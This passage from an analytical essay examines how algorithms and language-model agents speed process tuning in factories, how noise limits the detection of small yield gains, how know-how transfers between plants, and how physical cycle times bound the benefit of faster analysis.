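Here m is the predicted yield, s is the uncertainty as a standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose the best yield so far is 80 percent. A combination with a predicted yield of 81 percent and an uncertainty of 1 point has an expected improvement of 1.1 points. Another, with a predicted yield of 78 percent and an uncertainty of 6 points, has an expected improvement of 1.5 points. The software chooses the second because its yield might turn out to be much higher. As trials accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the software mostly chooses combinations close to the best known settings.

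In this basic form, the software knows nothing about ovens or coatings. Everything it learns about them has to come from trials.

### Engineers and algorithms in an etching game

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at Lam Research to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide, one of many such steps in making a chip. Players chose values for 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows and power. A simulator calibrated on real data then returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes, and the player who met the target at the lowest cost won. A random recipe had about one chance in 33,000 of meeting the target.

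Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They usually submitted about four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in 95 percent of recipes. They all improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them finished after spending $105,000.

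Kanarik and colleagues had three versions of Bayesian optimization play 100 games each, starting from 32 random recipes. The algorithms beat the best engineer in only 13 of the 300 games. The researchers stopped most losing games at $105,000 but let one continue, and it cost $739,000.

They then gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to one of five handover points, along with narrower ranges for the settings. The narrower ranges alone made a random recipe about 90 times more likely to succeed. With the earliest handover, the algorithms still usually cost more than the engineer working alone. With the third handover, the best algorithm met the target at a median total cost of $52,000, about half the engineer's. Later handovers cost more because the engineer's fine-tuning added expense without helping the algorithm much.

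The halving is probably close to the most a company could expect from this method. Kanarik and colleagues found the best handover point by trying all five, whereas a company would have to pick one in advance. The simulator also lacked most of the noise and drift of a real etching machine, which they acknowledge could change the best handover point.

The game also counted dollars rather than time. The algorithms ran one recipe per batch so that each choice could use the previous result. At the game's prices, $40,000 buys 32 recipes in 8 batches of four, or 20 recipes in 20 batches of one. Running one recipe per batch uses fewer wafers but needs two and a half times as many learning cycles, which could lengthen a ramp-up if each cycle is slow. Some versions of Bayesian optimization avoid this by choosing several trials at once, but each choice is then based on less information.

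### Language models as experimenters

Language models are trained on a great deal of chemistry and engineering text, so they might supply some of the knowledge that the etching algorithms lacked. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this on a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each reaction stops once the surface is full, so engineers look for the shortest dose of each gas that fills it. If one dose is long enough, the fraction of full growth is 1 − e^(−kt), where t is the other gas's dose time and k is its reaction rate. For a fast gas with k = 5 per second, a dose of 0.2 seconds gives 63 percent of full growth and a dose of 1 second gives 99 percent.

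Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 received only a short description of the task and a first guess at the doses. Across five simulated processes, they needed about 5 to 26 trials on average, similar to the number of data points in published experiments by people. On a process where o3 had no first guess, a hint that one of the gases had a low pressure cut its average from 21 trials to 13.

The agents were worse at deciding when to stop. They reported success in all but one of the runs that began with a first guess, but when that guess was far too short for a slow process, their final settings averaged only 92 percent of full growth with o3 and 86 percent with GPT-5. Repeated runs on the same process ended with quite different doses, and in one set of ten, three runs ended with settings the agent had never tried. When Yanguas-Gil added a flaw that made growth continue indefinitely, o3 detected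 it in only three to six runs out of ten, mostly when it had happened to test long doses. A plant could prevent some of these errors by always requiring the agent to test its final setting and a longer dose before it finishes.

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have since run physical experiments. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix three food dyes with water until the mixture absorbed light like a target sample at three wavelengths. Either Bayesian optimization or Claude Opus 5 chose each mixture, with a limit of 48 trials:

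| Target | Trials with Bayesian optimization | Trials with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

Claude was not told that the task involved colour, so its lead did not come from knowledge about dyes. It first tested an equal mixture and then each liquid alone, five trials in all, and then fitted simple curves to the results. Bayesian optimization used random mixtures for its first 12 trials, so a better choice of starting mixtures would have reduced Claude's lead. Qin and colleagues ran each method only once per target, which is too few runs to show how large the advantage is. Each trial took about four and a half minutes of physical work and 19 seconds of planning by Claude, so nearly all the time saved came from running fewer trials.

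Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, tried an agent on a laboratory machine that deposits thin films. The goal was a mirror of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick to within 3 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 handled all the runs that produced a mirror. It first used the laboratory's recorded deposition rates to calculate how long to deposit each layer, and two mirrors made this way came out about 20 percent too thick. The carbon was depositing about 30 percent faster than the records showed.

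The agent then fitted a simple rule to the two results:

thickness = rate × (time − dead time)

The dead time is about the first six seconds of each deposit, when nothing is added. With the corrected times, the error on the next mirror was 2.26 percent, and a second correction reduced it to 0.79 percent. Bayesian optimization could also have searched for better layer times, but the agent had a physical rule with very few unknowns, so two corrections were enough.

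In the same trial, the machine once ran a complete recipe with an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load it and the agent had no way of checking. The agent also used a ruthenium deposition rate measured on very thin layers for a thicker base layer, which came out a third too thin. Penkov and colleagues never made the human-designed mirror they had planned for comparison, so the result does not show that the agent was faster than an engineer. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software.

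### Measured gains in self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published measurements of how much these systems reduce the number of experiments. The median reduction was sixfold, with a range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. The reduction tended to be larger when there were more settings to tune.

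Most of these comparisons were with random sampling, which no competent engineer would use. The figure of 1.3 comes from a simulated search for the best temperature, in which Bayesian optimization took 10 trials and human experts took 13 or 14. In the trial-and-error models with γd\* = 3, a plant that got six times as much from each trial would have costs 45 percent lower at a given output, but a plant that got 1.3 times as much would have costs only 8 percent lower.

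Adesiji and colleagues also describe a comparison between an algorithm and 50 expert chemists trying to raise the yield of a reaction. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 percent higher. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. As in the etching game, people did better at the start and the algorithm did better later. A language model that chose the first experiments as well as an expert could remove the need for people to start the work and then hand it over to an algorithm. The dye experiment gives some reason to think this is possible.

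Some of these laboratories work on processes that a factory could use. *A self-driving laboratory optimizes a scalable materials manufacturing process* reports making palladium films twice as conductive as the best previously made by a spray method. Such laboratory gains do not always carry over to a factory.

### How random variation hides small gains

A production line gives different yields on different days even when nobody changes anything. To find out whether a new setting is better, engineers have to run both settings often enough for the difference to stand out. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule for the number of runs:

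runs needed for each setting ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the true difference between the settings. The rule gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a 5 percent risk of reporting one when there is none.

The factor of 16 comes from the uncertainty in comparing two averages. With n runs at each setting, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). For the chosen error rates, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, with 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the chance of detection. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or about 16σ²/δ².

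If yield varies by five points from run to run, confirming a gain of one point takes 400 runs at each setting, or 800 altogether:

| True gain in yield | Runs per setting if σ is 5 points | Runs per setting if σ is 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 4 |
| 2 points | 100 | 25 |
| 1 point | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5 points | 1,600 | 400 |

A run here usually means a batch, not a single unit. A battery plant may make 10,000 cells from one batch of electrode slurry, and poor slurry will make all of them worse. Measuring more of those cells therefore adds little information about how the next batch will turn out.

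At the start of a ramp-up, noise may not matter much. A fault that lowers yield by 20 points is obvious after a run or two, just as the 20 percent error in the X-ray mirrors was obvious because two mirrors from the same recipe agreed to within 0.8 percent. Later, the remaining gains are smaller, and halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A plant's learning can therefore slow even when its engineers have many good ideas, because they can no longer tell which ones work.

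Choosing experiments cleverly does not remove this problem, and it can make engineers overconfident. If they test 48 equally good recipes once each and yield varies with a standard deviation of five points, the best will look about 11 points better than the average by luck. Claude reached a similar limit in the dye experiment. After concluding that the remaining error was noise, it used many of its last trials to repeat nearly the same mixture to try to get a lucky reading. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise sharply increased the number of trials that Bayesian optimization needed on the most complicated problems.

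A plant does not always need the certainty built into the formula. With 50 runs at each setting instead of 400, adopting the setting with the better results would be right about 84 percent of the time, and a wrong choice would lower yield by only one point. That may be a sensible way to run a ramp-up if switching is cheap, but it would be reckless for a change that could damage a machine or cause a safety fault in the field.

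### Getting more from each run

The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of σ, so halving the noise cuts it by three-quarters. Better sensors reduce only the part of the noise that comes from measurement. If σ is five points, made up of three points of measurement error and four points of real variation (3² + 4² = 5²), a perfect sensor reduces the number of runs needed from 400 to 256.

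Engineers may need even fewer batches if they split each one and process half at each setting, so that a poor slurry affects both halves equally. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) shows that, in online experiments that use each subject as its own control, the required sample shrinks in proportion to the variance. If the two halves of a batch share 90 percent of their variance, about 40 split batches can replace 400 full batches at each setting. This does not work for steps that must process the whole batch at one setting, such as a furnace run at a single temperature.

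AI can also predict part of the variation in yield. A model trained on past runs could estimate the effects of humidity, the supplier's material and the state of the machine, and engineers could subtract that estimate before comparing settings. If the model explained three-quarters of the variance, they would need 100 runs instead of 400. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) tests a similar adjustment in simulations of a system that alternates between having a change switched on and off. With the best adjustment, the experiments had an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect after about three days, compared with two weeks without adjustment. The simulations did not model factories, but a continuous line that can run only one setting at a time has much the same problem.

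Pooling data from several lines saves time but does not reduce the total number of batches needed. If the change has the same effect on ten similar lines, each could run 40 batches at each setting instead of one line running 400. Running more experiments per day also helps only if the results are independent. Nanowerk (2025) reported a technique that lets self-driving laboratories collect at least ten times more data than before, but ten readings from one batch are all affected by whatever was unusual about that batch.

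Engineers can also test several settings in the same runs. If they switch each of ten settings independently between two values across 800 batches, every batch provides information about all ten, so they can detect a one-point effect of each setting with the number of batches that a single comparison would have taken. The engineers in the etching game almost never worked this way, perhaps because changing many things at once makes it hard to explain a result. Software can easily separate the effects, so this could be one of the cheapest improvements a plant could make.

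### From one step to hundreds

A chip goes through hundreds of process steps, and the one etching step in Lam's game had 11 settings. *Data-driven optimization* (2026) says Bayesian optimization is sensible for a few settings with a smooth response but performs poorly with tight budgets and dozens of process parameters. Adesiji and colleagues found that its advantage over random sampling peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting. If that held for a line with 300 steps and 11 settings per step, searching all the settings together would take at least 33,000 runs of the whole line. Their evidence covers at most ten settings, so this is a rough figure, but no plant could do anywhere near that many runs.

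Engineers avoid such a search by giving each step its own target, such as a film thickness or a hole width, and tuning the step until it meets that target. This also removes much of the noise. Suppose final yield varies by five points and 100 steps contribute equally and independently to that variation. Each step then contributes half a point. If engineers can measure a step's effect on yield right after the step, confirming a one-point gain takes 4 runs at each setting instead of 400. Sensors between steps may therefore speed up learning more than a better algorithm for choosing experiments, as long as their measurements predict whether the finished product will work.

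Separate targets for each step stop working when steps interact, because the best setting for one step then depends on another. Three hundred steps form almost 45,000 pairs. In most pairs, the steps presumably have little effect on each other, but someone has to identify the exceptions from knowledge of the process rather than by searching every combination.

Tuning lithography software is a small version of this problem. Engineers write recipes that adjust the pattern on a mask so that shapes print correctly. A recipe can contain thousands of local rules for particular shapes, and a rule that fixes one spot can interfere with others. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model process manuals, tools for examining the layout and a record of lessons from its earlier trials. In each of 20 cases, the model could evaluate ten changes with commercial lithography software.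 On average, the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on the transistor-gate layer, and from 22.1 to 15.7 nanometres on a wiring layer.

Bayesian optimization with the same ten evaluations reached only 17.9 and 21.8 nanometres. It could adjust only the settings chosen in advance, while the language model could add new rules for the spots that had printed badly. Keeping a record of earlier trials also helped, but less, since the system still reached 8.1 and 16.1 nanometres without it. Six other language models also reduced the errors on both layers, so the approach does not depend on one model. Progress on the wiring layer was slower. In the one wiring case that Li and colleagues continued for 100 trials, the worst error still fell from 12.5 nanometres at trial 57 to 10.9 at the end.

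This is good evidence that AI can search among interacting corrections when each trial is a calculation. The software used a fixed model of the printing process, so the system never had to distinguish real improvements from random variation. On a production line with five-point variation, ten trials would not be enough to confirm a five-point gain from one change, let alone determine how several changes interact.

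Experiments on a running chip line also put later steps at risk. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, warns that contamination or low yield can carry through several steps before anyone detects it. The recipe for the first X-ray mirrors passed every automatic check but still produced layers 20 percent too thick, which could have spoiled many wafers on a production line. A plant would probably have to limit an agent to small changes or to test wafers, and small changes take the most runs to evaluate.

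Algorithms may help most when a process already works on one machine and only needs retuning for another. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could then take over from the engineers much earlier, because the search starts close to the target and needs little of the broad exploration that their engineers did better than the algorithms.

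## Copying know-how from one plant to another

A second plant that starts with even a small part of the first plant's experience avoids most of the high early costs, though it may still have to make many units before it fully catches up. In chipmaking, a producer seems to learn between a seventh and a third as much from a unit made by another producer as from one of its own. Plants in the same company probably learn more from each other, but researchers have measured that much less well. AI could raise the share that carries over by passing on records and software faster than people do, but it could not remove the differences between two sets of machines.

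### What producers learn from each other

American shipyards built similar ships at many sites during the Second World War, so researchers can check whether yards gained from other yards' experience. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found some evidence that they did, because yards that started later were more productive than those that started early. Once a yard was building ships, however, it seemed to gain nothing further from the others. This may be because a new yard can adopt a better method before its workers get used to a worse one. But some of the early yards laid keels before their cranes had arrived, so the late starters may simply have been better equipped.

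Using new shipyard data, Thornton and Thompson (2001) concluded in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* that learning from other yards may have added more to a yard's productivity than its own experience. They also found that any one yard had only a small effect on another, but these effects could add up because there were so many yards. For example, the other yards together built about seven times as many Liberty ships as the Calship yard. If Calship learned a seventh as much from each ship built elsewhere as from each of its own, it would have learned equally from both sources.

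For memory chips there are firmer numbers. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed 32 firms through seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. In simplified form, they measured each firm's experience as

experience = own output + w × output of other producers

where w is the value of somebody else's chip compared with one of the firm's own. On average w was about 0.3, and it was about the same for producers at home and abroad. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience. Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They acknowledge that the method behind their more precise estimates may overstate w.

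Experience making one generation of chips helped little in making the next. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. A company that copies a plant to make the same product can therefore expect to keep much more of its know-how than one that builds a plant for the product's successor.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a smaller w for more recent chips, using orders that chip designers placed between 2004 and 2019 with foundries, the plants that make chips for other companies. Costs fell by 22 percent with each doubling of experience, and w was 0.14, so a foundry learned about seven times as much from its own wafer as from a foreign one. Counting only a producer's own output of the same technology lowered the estimated learning rate to 4.5 percent.

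This estimate depends heavily on the prices at which new producers entered. Chinese foundries entered the market for 90-nanometre chips at a much lower price than the Taiwanese and Japanese pioneers had charged, and Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of the gap to what China had learned from those pioneers. They cannot rule out that China subsidised its early production, although latecomers in other countries also entered at lower prices. Their data identify foundries only by country, so they treat each country as a single producer.

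Neither chip study shows how knowledge passed between producers. Engineers may have changed jobs, and firms may have licensed technology or formed joint ventures, though Irwin and Klenow could not detect stronger learning between joint-venture partners. Equipment makers probably spread knowledge too. If a foundry helps a supplier improve a lithography machine, the next customer buys the improvement along with the machine. Producers can therefore already buy some of what looks like learning from each other, and AI would add nothing to that part.

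### How much of the curve a second plant skips

Take again a line on an 80 percent curve, whose first unit costs $100,000 and whose thousandth costs $10,800. A second plant opens after the first has made 1,000 units and inherits a share w of that experience. By the Stanford Research Institute's formula for earlier experience, its own unit number n then costs

$100,000 × (1,000 × w + n)^(−0.322)

| Share inherited | Cost of the second plant's first unit | Units needed to reach $10,800 | Months at 100 units a month |
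|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 14% | $20,300 | 860 | 8.6 |
| 30% | $15,900 | 700 | 7 |
| 70% | $12,100 | 300 | 3 |
| 90% | $11,200 | 100 | 1 |

At 14 percent, the second plant skips almost 90 percent of the fall in cost but only 14 percent of the units. A company that mainly fears heavy losses in the first weeks therefore gets most of the benefit from fairly crude copying, but a company that has promised customers a mature line by a certain date needs to copy a much larger share.

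The 14 and 30 percent rows use the weights for rival producers, who have good reasons to hide what they know. A company copying its own plant should do better, but Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants and could not test this. They quote two conflicting accounts. IBM engineers reported in 1982 that the company's plants in Burlington, Vermont, and Sindelfingen, Germany, regularly compared the causes of lost yield on the same memory chip. Measuring each cause separately showed exactly where the plants differed, and yields rose at both. Kimura held in a 1988 study of the Japanese industry that lessons carry over only partly between plants, because yield often depends on conditions in a particular plant.

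Studies of factory shifts come closer to measuring how much know-how transfers. Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, studied a plant that added a second shift several months after it opened. A substantial part of the first shift's knowledge carried over to the second, but not all of it. Both shifts used the same machines, so if all the plant's knowledge had been in its equipment, the second shift would have matched the first immediately. Once both shifts were running, each gained only part of what the other learned. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, returned to the question because it matters to managers planning additional facilities.

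The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied did better, since its second shift started with fewer defects than the first shift had at the time. But a second shift uses the same machines, with every adjustment people have made to them. A second plant will probably inherit less, because it gets different machines built to the same drawings. The wire maker Bekaert found that lines can be hard to copy even within one company.

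### Whether plants forget

A plant can also lose experience, so a second plant may inherit knowledge that the first is already losing. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard examined the labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. By plane 112, hours had fallen to about a sixth of the first plane's. They then rose to a late peak at plane 181, in March 1980. A strike at the end of 1977 might explain a brief increase, but not a peak more than two years later.

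Benkard could reproduce both the fall and the rise by letting experience fade:

experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + this month's output

At this rate, a plant retains 61 percent of its experience after a year. Experience stops growing when it reaches 25 months' worth of production, because the monthly loss then equals the monthly output. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Its experience would level off at about 8 planes at the slowest rate and about 88 at the fastest, however many it had built before.

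Lockheed lost know-how quickly partly because of how it staffed its lines. Building an airliner takes a lot of manual work, and under the union contract a single vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes, each requiring retraining. A highly automated line might lose less know-how. Also, when Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, only about 70 percent of the experience carried over, even though the same plants built both versions.

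Argote and colleagues reported that knowledge faded rapidly at the wartime shipyards. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records and found much less forgetting, possibly none. Thompson could control for changes in the mix of ships, which may explain part of the difference. Benkard similarly found that forgetting at Lockheed looked faster before accounting for the new version of the plane. Some of what researchers call forgetting is probably a switch to a product for which the old knowledge is less useful.

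If a second plant lost experience at Lockheed's rate, it would need enough output to replace what it lost. A plant that inherited 900 units' worth of experience would lose 36 units' worth in the first month. Its total experience would still grow if it built 100 units a month, but would shrink if it built only 10. Good records would slow the loss because they remain when workers retire or change jobs. However, even accurate records become less useful as the product and the machines change.

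### Copying everything and changing nothing

In about 1991, Intel adopted a strict policy, called copy-exactly, for transferring a process to a new factory. Terwiesch and Xu describe the policy, which requires the new factory to use the same equipment and recipe as the plant that developed the process. Engineers may not make any changes, even improvements, until the ramp-up is over and the factory is producing in high volume at a high yield.

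Under the policy, Intel must buy the old machines even if better ones are on the market by the time the volume factory opens. A marketing director at an equipment maker complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". Most competitors knew about the policy and chose not to follow it.

In return, the new factory is supposed to continue from the yield that the development plant had reached. Terwiesch and Xu compare Intel's last ramp without the policy, for its 1.0-micron process, with a later ramp that used it, for the 0.5-micron process. Yield dropped when the older process moved into volume production, while the newer process continued along the development plant's yield curve. The comparison covers two ramps at one company, which had several years between them to improve in other ways, and the Intel Foundation helped fund the research. The policy also did not guarantee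 a smooth start, since Intel later had yield trouble with a 0.18-micron version of the Pentium.

Terwiesch and Xu's model explains why a company might refuse even a free improvement. The model tracks how well the staff can carry out the current recipe, which they call knowledge, and how far the company has improved the recipe itself:

change in knowledge = α × learning effort − β × recipe change

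Here α is the speed of learning, and β is the amount of knowledge that each change makes irrelevant. More knowledge raises yield, with diminishing returns. A better recipe lowers the cost of processing a unit. The cost of a good unit is the processing cost divided by the yield. A change to the recipe lowers the processing cost, but it also lowers the yield because some existing knowledge no longer applies.

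Suppose a change cuts the cost of processing a unit from $100 to $95. Early in the ramp, when yield is 60 percent, the disruption from the change lowers yield to 54 percent. Each good unit then costs $176 instead of $167, so the change temporarily raises costs. Later, when yield is 90 percent and the staff understand the process well, the same disruption might lower yield by only one point. Each good unit then costs $107 instead of $111, so the change saves money immediately.

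The best policy in the model therefore has a threshold. If knowledge is below it, the company should change nothing and put all its effort into carrying out the existing recipe. In one of their numerical examples, lowering the starting level of knowledge was enough to produce a complete freeze for the first two periods. The case for a freeze is stronger when:

- the process is hard to learn or very sensitive to small changes
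- the product will sell for only a short time, so a few weeks of low yield cost a large part of the total profit
- demand grows steeply at the start

A pilot plant is different because it has no sales to protect. In that version of the model, the company should learn and change the recipe at steady rates until launch. This is a good argument for running AI-chosen experiments in the development plant and then keeping the recipe fixed at the copied plants for a while. If every new factory had its own optimizer adjusting settings from the first day, the recipes would soon differ, and engineers would find it harder to tell whether a fault at one site had a known remedy at another.

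AI could also weaken the case for freezing. If software predicted the side effects of a change, β would be smaller, and if it helped staff recover their yield faster, α would be larger. Both could make earlier changes worthwhile, although Terwiesch and Xu show that a larger α does not always do so. The model treats disruption as known, but engineers often cannot say how much damage a real change will do.

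TSMC's first plant in Arizona is a more recent case of copying a chip process. The company announced the plant in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, delayed the start to 2025 because too few workers had the skills to install the equipment. He said TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a TSMC executive, Rick Cassidy, had said early yields in Arizona were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC told investors in January 2025 that the plant had begun volume production on its 4-nanometre process in the previous quarter, with a yield comparable to Taiwan's.

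These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a mature process can be moved overseas with little loss of yield. The move still took more than four years from announcement to volume production, and the delay TSMC reported came from installing machines, not from learning to run them. TSMC also sent people to the new plant, so its success does not show how well documents and software alone would have transferred the process.

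### What AI could copy and what it could not

Companies could copy recipes and control programs long before AI, but they could not easily copy what their most experienced engineers knew, such as which of 50 possible causes to check first when a certain defect appears. A diagnostic model trained on the first plant's faults would contain some of that knowledge, and the second plant could have the model before its first trial batch.

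Records of past faults may be the most useful of these files. If a camera at the second plant failed to find its position on a board, operators could learn within seconds that loose screws and yellow boards had both caused this before. Most factories have such information in shift logs, emails and repair orders that nobody at another site would read. Language models are well suited to turning these into records that staff can search.

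AI could also keep two plants running the same way. IBM's engineers compared their plants' yields periodically, which took hard work on both sides of the Atlantic. Software could compare every production step every day and report when the plants started to differ. This would work only if both plants measured the same things in the same way, which is easier to arrange before they open than after.

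A robot's control policy, the trained program that turns camera images into movements, is also a file. If 50 arms of the same model insert the same connector, a company can train the skill once and install it on all of them. But conditions will vary slightly between stations. One camera may sit a few millimetres off, one gripper may be worn, and the second plant's connectors may be made of slightly stiffer plastic. Training on varied conditions helps a policy handle the kinds of differences included in its training. For other differences, each station needs some trials of its own, and the company can add the results to the training data for every other station.

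Process settings have the same problem. An exact copy can give a different product, as happened with the first X-ray mirrors that Penkov and colleagues' agent made from recorded deposition rates. The second plant needs to reproduce the result of each step, such as the thickness of a layer, which may require different settings on each machine. Retuning a single known step can be quick, as it was for those mirrors, but a whole line may need such corrections at hundreds of steps, some of which interact.

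Other differences are outside the machines. The new site may have harder water, damper air or a less stable power supply. Its suppliers may meet the same specification with a material that differs in properties nobody thought to specify. AI can list the differences that sensors at both plants record, but it cannot copy a fact that nobody at the first plant has noticed, such as that the process works only because the local water contains very little of some mineral.

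An AI system could learn some tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. Cameras and microphones could record how an experienced operator clears a jam or what a failing bearing sounds like. But the company has to make these recordings while the first plant is still ramping up and the people who solved its problems are still there. Two years later, the fixes will still be in the equipment, often with no record of why somebody moved a bracket or slowed a conveyor.

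Plants can keep sharing know-how after they open. Suppose ten plants start together on an 80 percent curve and produce at the same rate. If each plant's output counts fully for all the others (w = 1), every plant has ten times the experience it would have alone, and its unit cost is 52 percent lower. The saving is 51 percent if w is 0.9 and 23 percent if w is 0.14.

Ten plants that open on the same day will also duplicate some of their learning, because all of them will probably run into the most common faults in the first week. Pooling helps more with rare faults. Ten plants together will, on average, see a fault that affects one unit in 10,000 ten times sooner than a single plant would, and the other nine can then look for it before it causes them any losses. A company could avoid the duplicated effort by opening one plant a few months before the rest, but that would delay the others.

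### A plant that inherits 90 percent

Suppose that good records and AI tools let a second plant inherit 90 percent of the experience from the first plant's 1,000 units. According to the table, the second plant's first unit costs $11,200, only about 3 percent more than the first plant's latest, and the second plant catches up after 100 units. If a conventional transfer would have carried over 70 percent, AI lets the plant catch up 200 units sooner. That is two months at 100 units a month, or 20 months at 10 units a month.

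This calculation spreads the missing tenth of experience evenly, so every step costs slightly more. In a real plant, the loss is more likely to fall on a few steps where the machines or materials differ. Suppose that experience carries over completely for steps that make up 90 percent of the cost, and that the plant has to learn the other 10 percent from the beginning. The first unit then costs $19,700, and the plant needs about 236 units, not 100, to get down to $10,800.

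Yield falls even more, because a unit has to survive every step. Suppose a process has 300 steps, each of which passes 99.95 percent of units once mature. The first plant's yield is then 86 percent. If the second plant copies 270 of the steps perfectly but the other 30 each pass only 97 percent of units at first, its initial yield is 35 percent.

If the second plant's engineers can measure the output of each step and compare it with the first plant's, they can find the 30 weak steps quickly and work on several at once. Without those measurements, they would know only that two-thirds of the finished units were bad, and might spend the first weeks checking steps that already matched the first plant's.

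## The physical time that each round of learning takes

Faster analysis cannot shorten the time a product spends on the machines. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, a chip plant that waits 12 weeks for finished wafers would complete its learning cycles only about 15 percent faster, while a car assembly plant could complete them about six times faster. AI can save a chip plant much more time by reducing the number of cycles or by letting engineers end a test early. The plant would still have to make many units to find rare faults and run some of them for a long time to see how they wear.

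### How much faster thinking helps

Let h be the thinking time in a learning cycle, meaning the days in which people or software interpret the last result, choose the next change and get approval for it. Let p be the physical time, meaning the days it takes to make the change, run units through the line and measure them. One cycle takes h + p days. If AI makes the thinking k times faster, the cycle takes h/k + p days, and

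speed-up = (h + p)/(h/k + p)

However large k becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1 + h/p, because the physical time stays the same. The same limit applies when programmers speed up only one part of a program, and computer scientists call it Amdahl's law.

| Example | Thinking time | Physical time | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant, finished wafers | 14 days | 84 days | 1.15 | 1.17 |
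| Chip plant, a few steps only | 14 days | 7 days | 2.5 | 3 |
| Car assembly | 14 days | 1 day | 6.3 | 15 |

The two weeks allowed for analysis in a chip plant are a guess. If that guess is right, AI would raise the number of learning cycles from 3.7 to 4.3 a year. If wafers take 14 to 20 weeks, as they do with advanced processes, even instant analysis would add only 10 to 14 percent more cycles.

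The two weeks for car assembly match the time between managers' visits to each team at the plant Levitt and colleagues studied. With a cycle of 2.4 days instead of 15, such a plant could complete 23 cycles in eight weeks, but only if its teams could act on a proposed remedy before the manager's next visit.

Intel's experience suggests that 12 weeks may be optimistic for a leading chip plant. In January, Tan and Zinsner (2026) told investors in *Intel 4Q2025 Earnings Call* that Intel had begun to shift its wafers towards server chips in the third quarter of 2025, and that the resulting wafers would not leave the factory until late in the first quarter of 2026, more than five months later. Intel probably made the shift gradually, so a single wafer may take less time.

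AI could also shorten the physical time by scheduling wafers better, since they spend much of their time in a plant queueing for machines. If better scheduling cut the 84 days to 56 and thinking became ten times faster, cycles would come 1.7 times as fast. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and its finance chief, David Zinsner, named better cycle times as one reason the company's factories beat their volume targets in the second quarter (*Intel Q22026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

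The formula also gives too pessimistic a result for changes made late in the process, because the full 12 weeks apply only to changes at the very beginning. If engineers change a step halfway along the line, they can apply the change to wafers that have already completed the first half and see finished chips in 6 weeks. If changes were spread evenly along the line, the average physical time would be 42 days, and making the thinking ten times faster would speed up the average cycle by 29 percent.

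### Fewer rounds, shorter tests and parallel lots

Suppose a chip ramp needs eight learning cycles, one after another, each with 14 days of thinking and 84 days of processing. AI could also affect the number of cycles and how far the wafers have to travel in each:

| Change | Length of the ramp |
|---|---|
| None | 784 days |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 683 days |
| Thinking 10 times faster, half as many cycles | 342 days |
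| Thinking 10 times faster, five of the eight cycles cut to 7 days of processing | 298 days |
| Thinking 10 times faster, four cycles, two of them cut to 7 days of processing | 188 days |

An AI system that reached the same conclusions as the engineers, but sooner, would save about three months, and the limit of 1.17 applies only to this kind of system. A system that chose more informative trials, or trials that need fewer process steps, could save well over a year. However, halving the number of cycles is about the best that AI-chosen experiments have achieved on single process steps, and a whole line is harder to improve.

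Engineers cut the processing time with short loops, in which wafers go through only the few steps under study. To tune an etch, for instance, they can deposit a layer, etch holes in it and measure the holes under a microscope without making a working transistor. A short loop can't show how a change affects later steps, so at least some cycles have to run through the whole process. The thinner plastic film that caused problems for the laser inspection machine in von Hippel and Tyre's study would have passed any test that ended before inspection.

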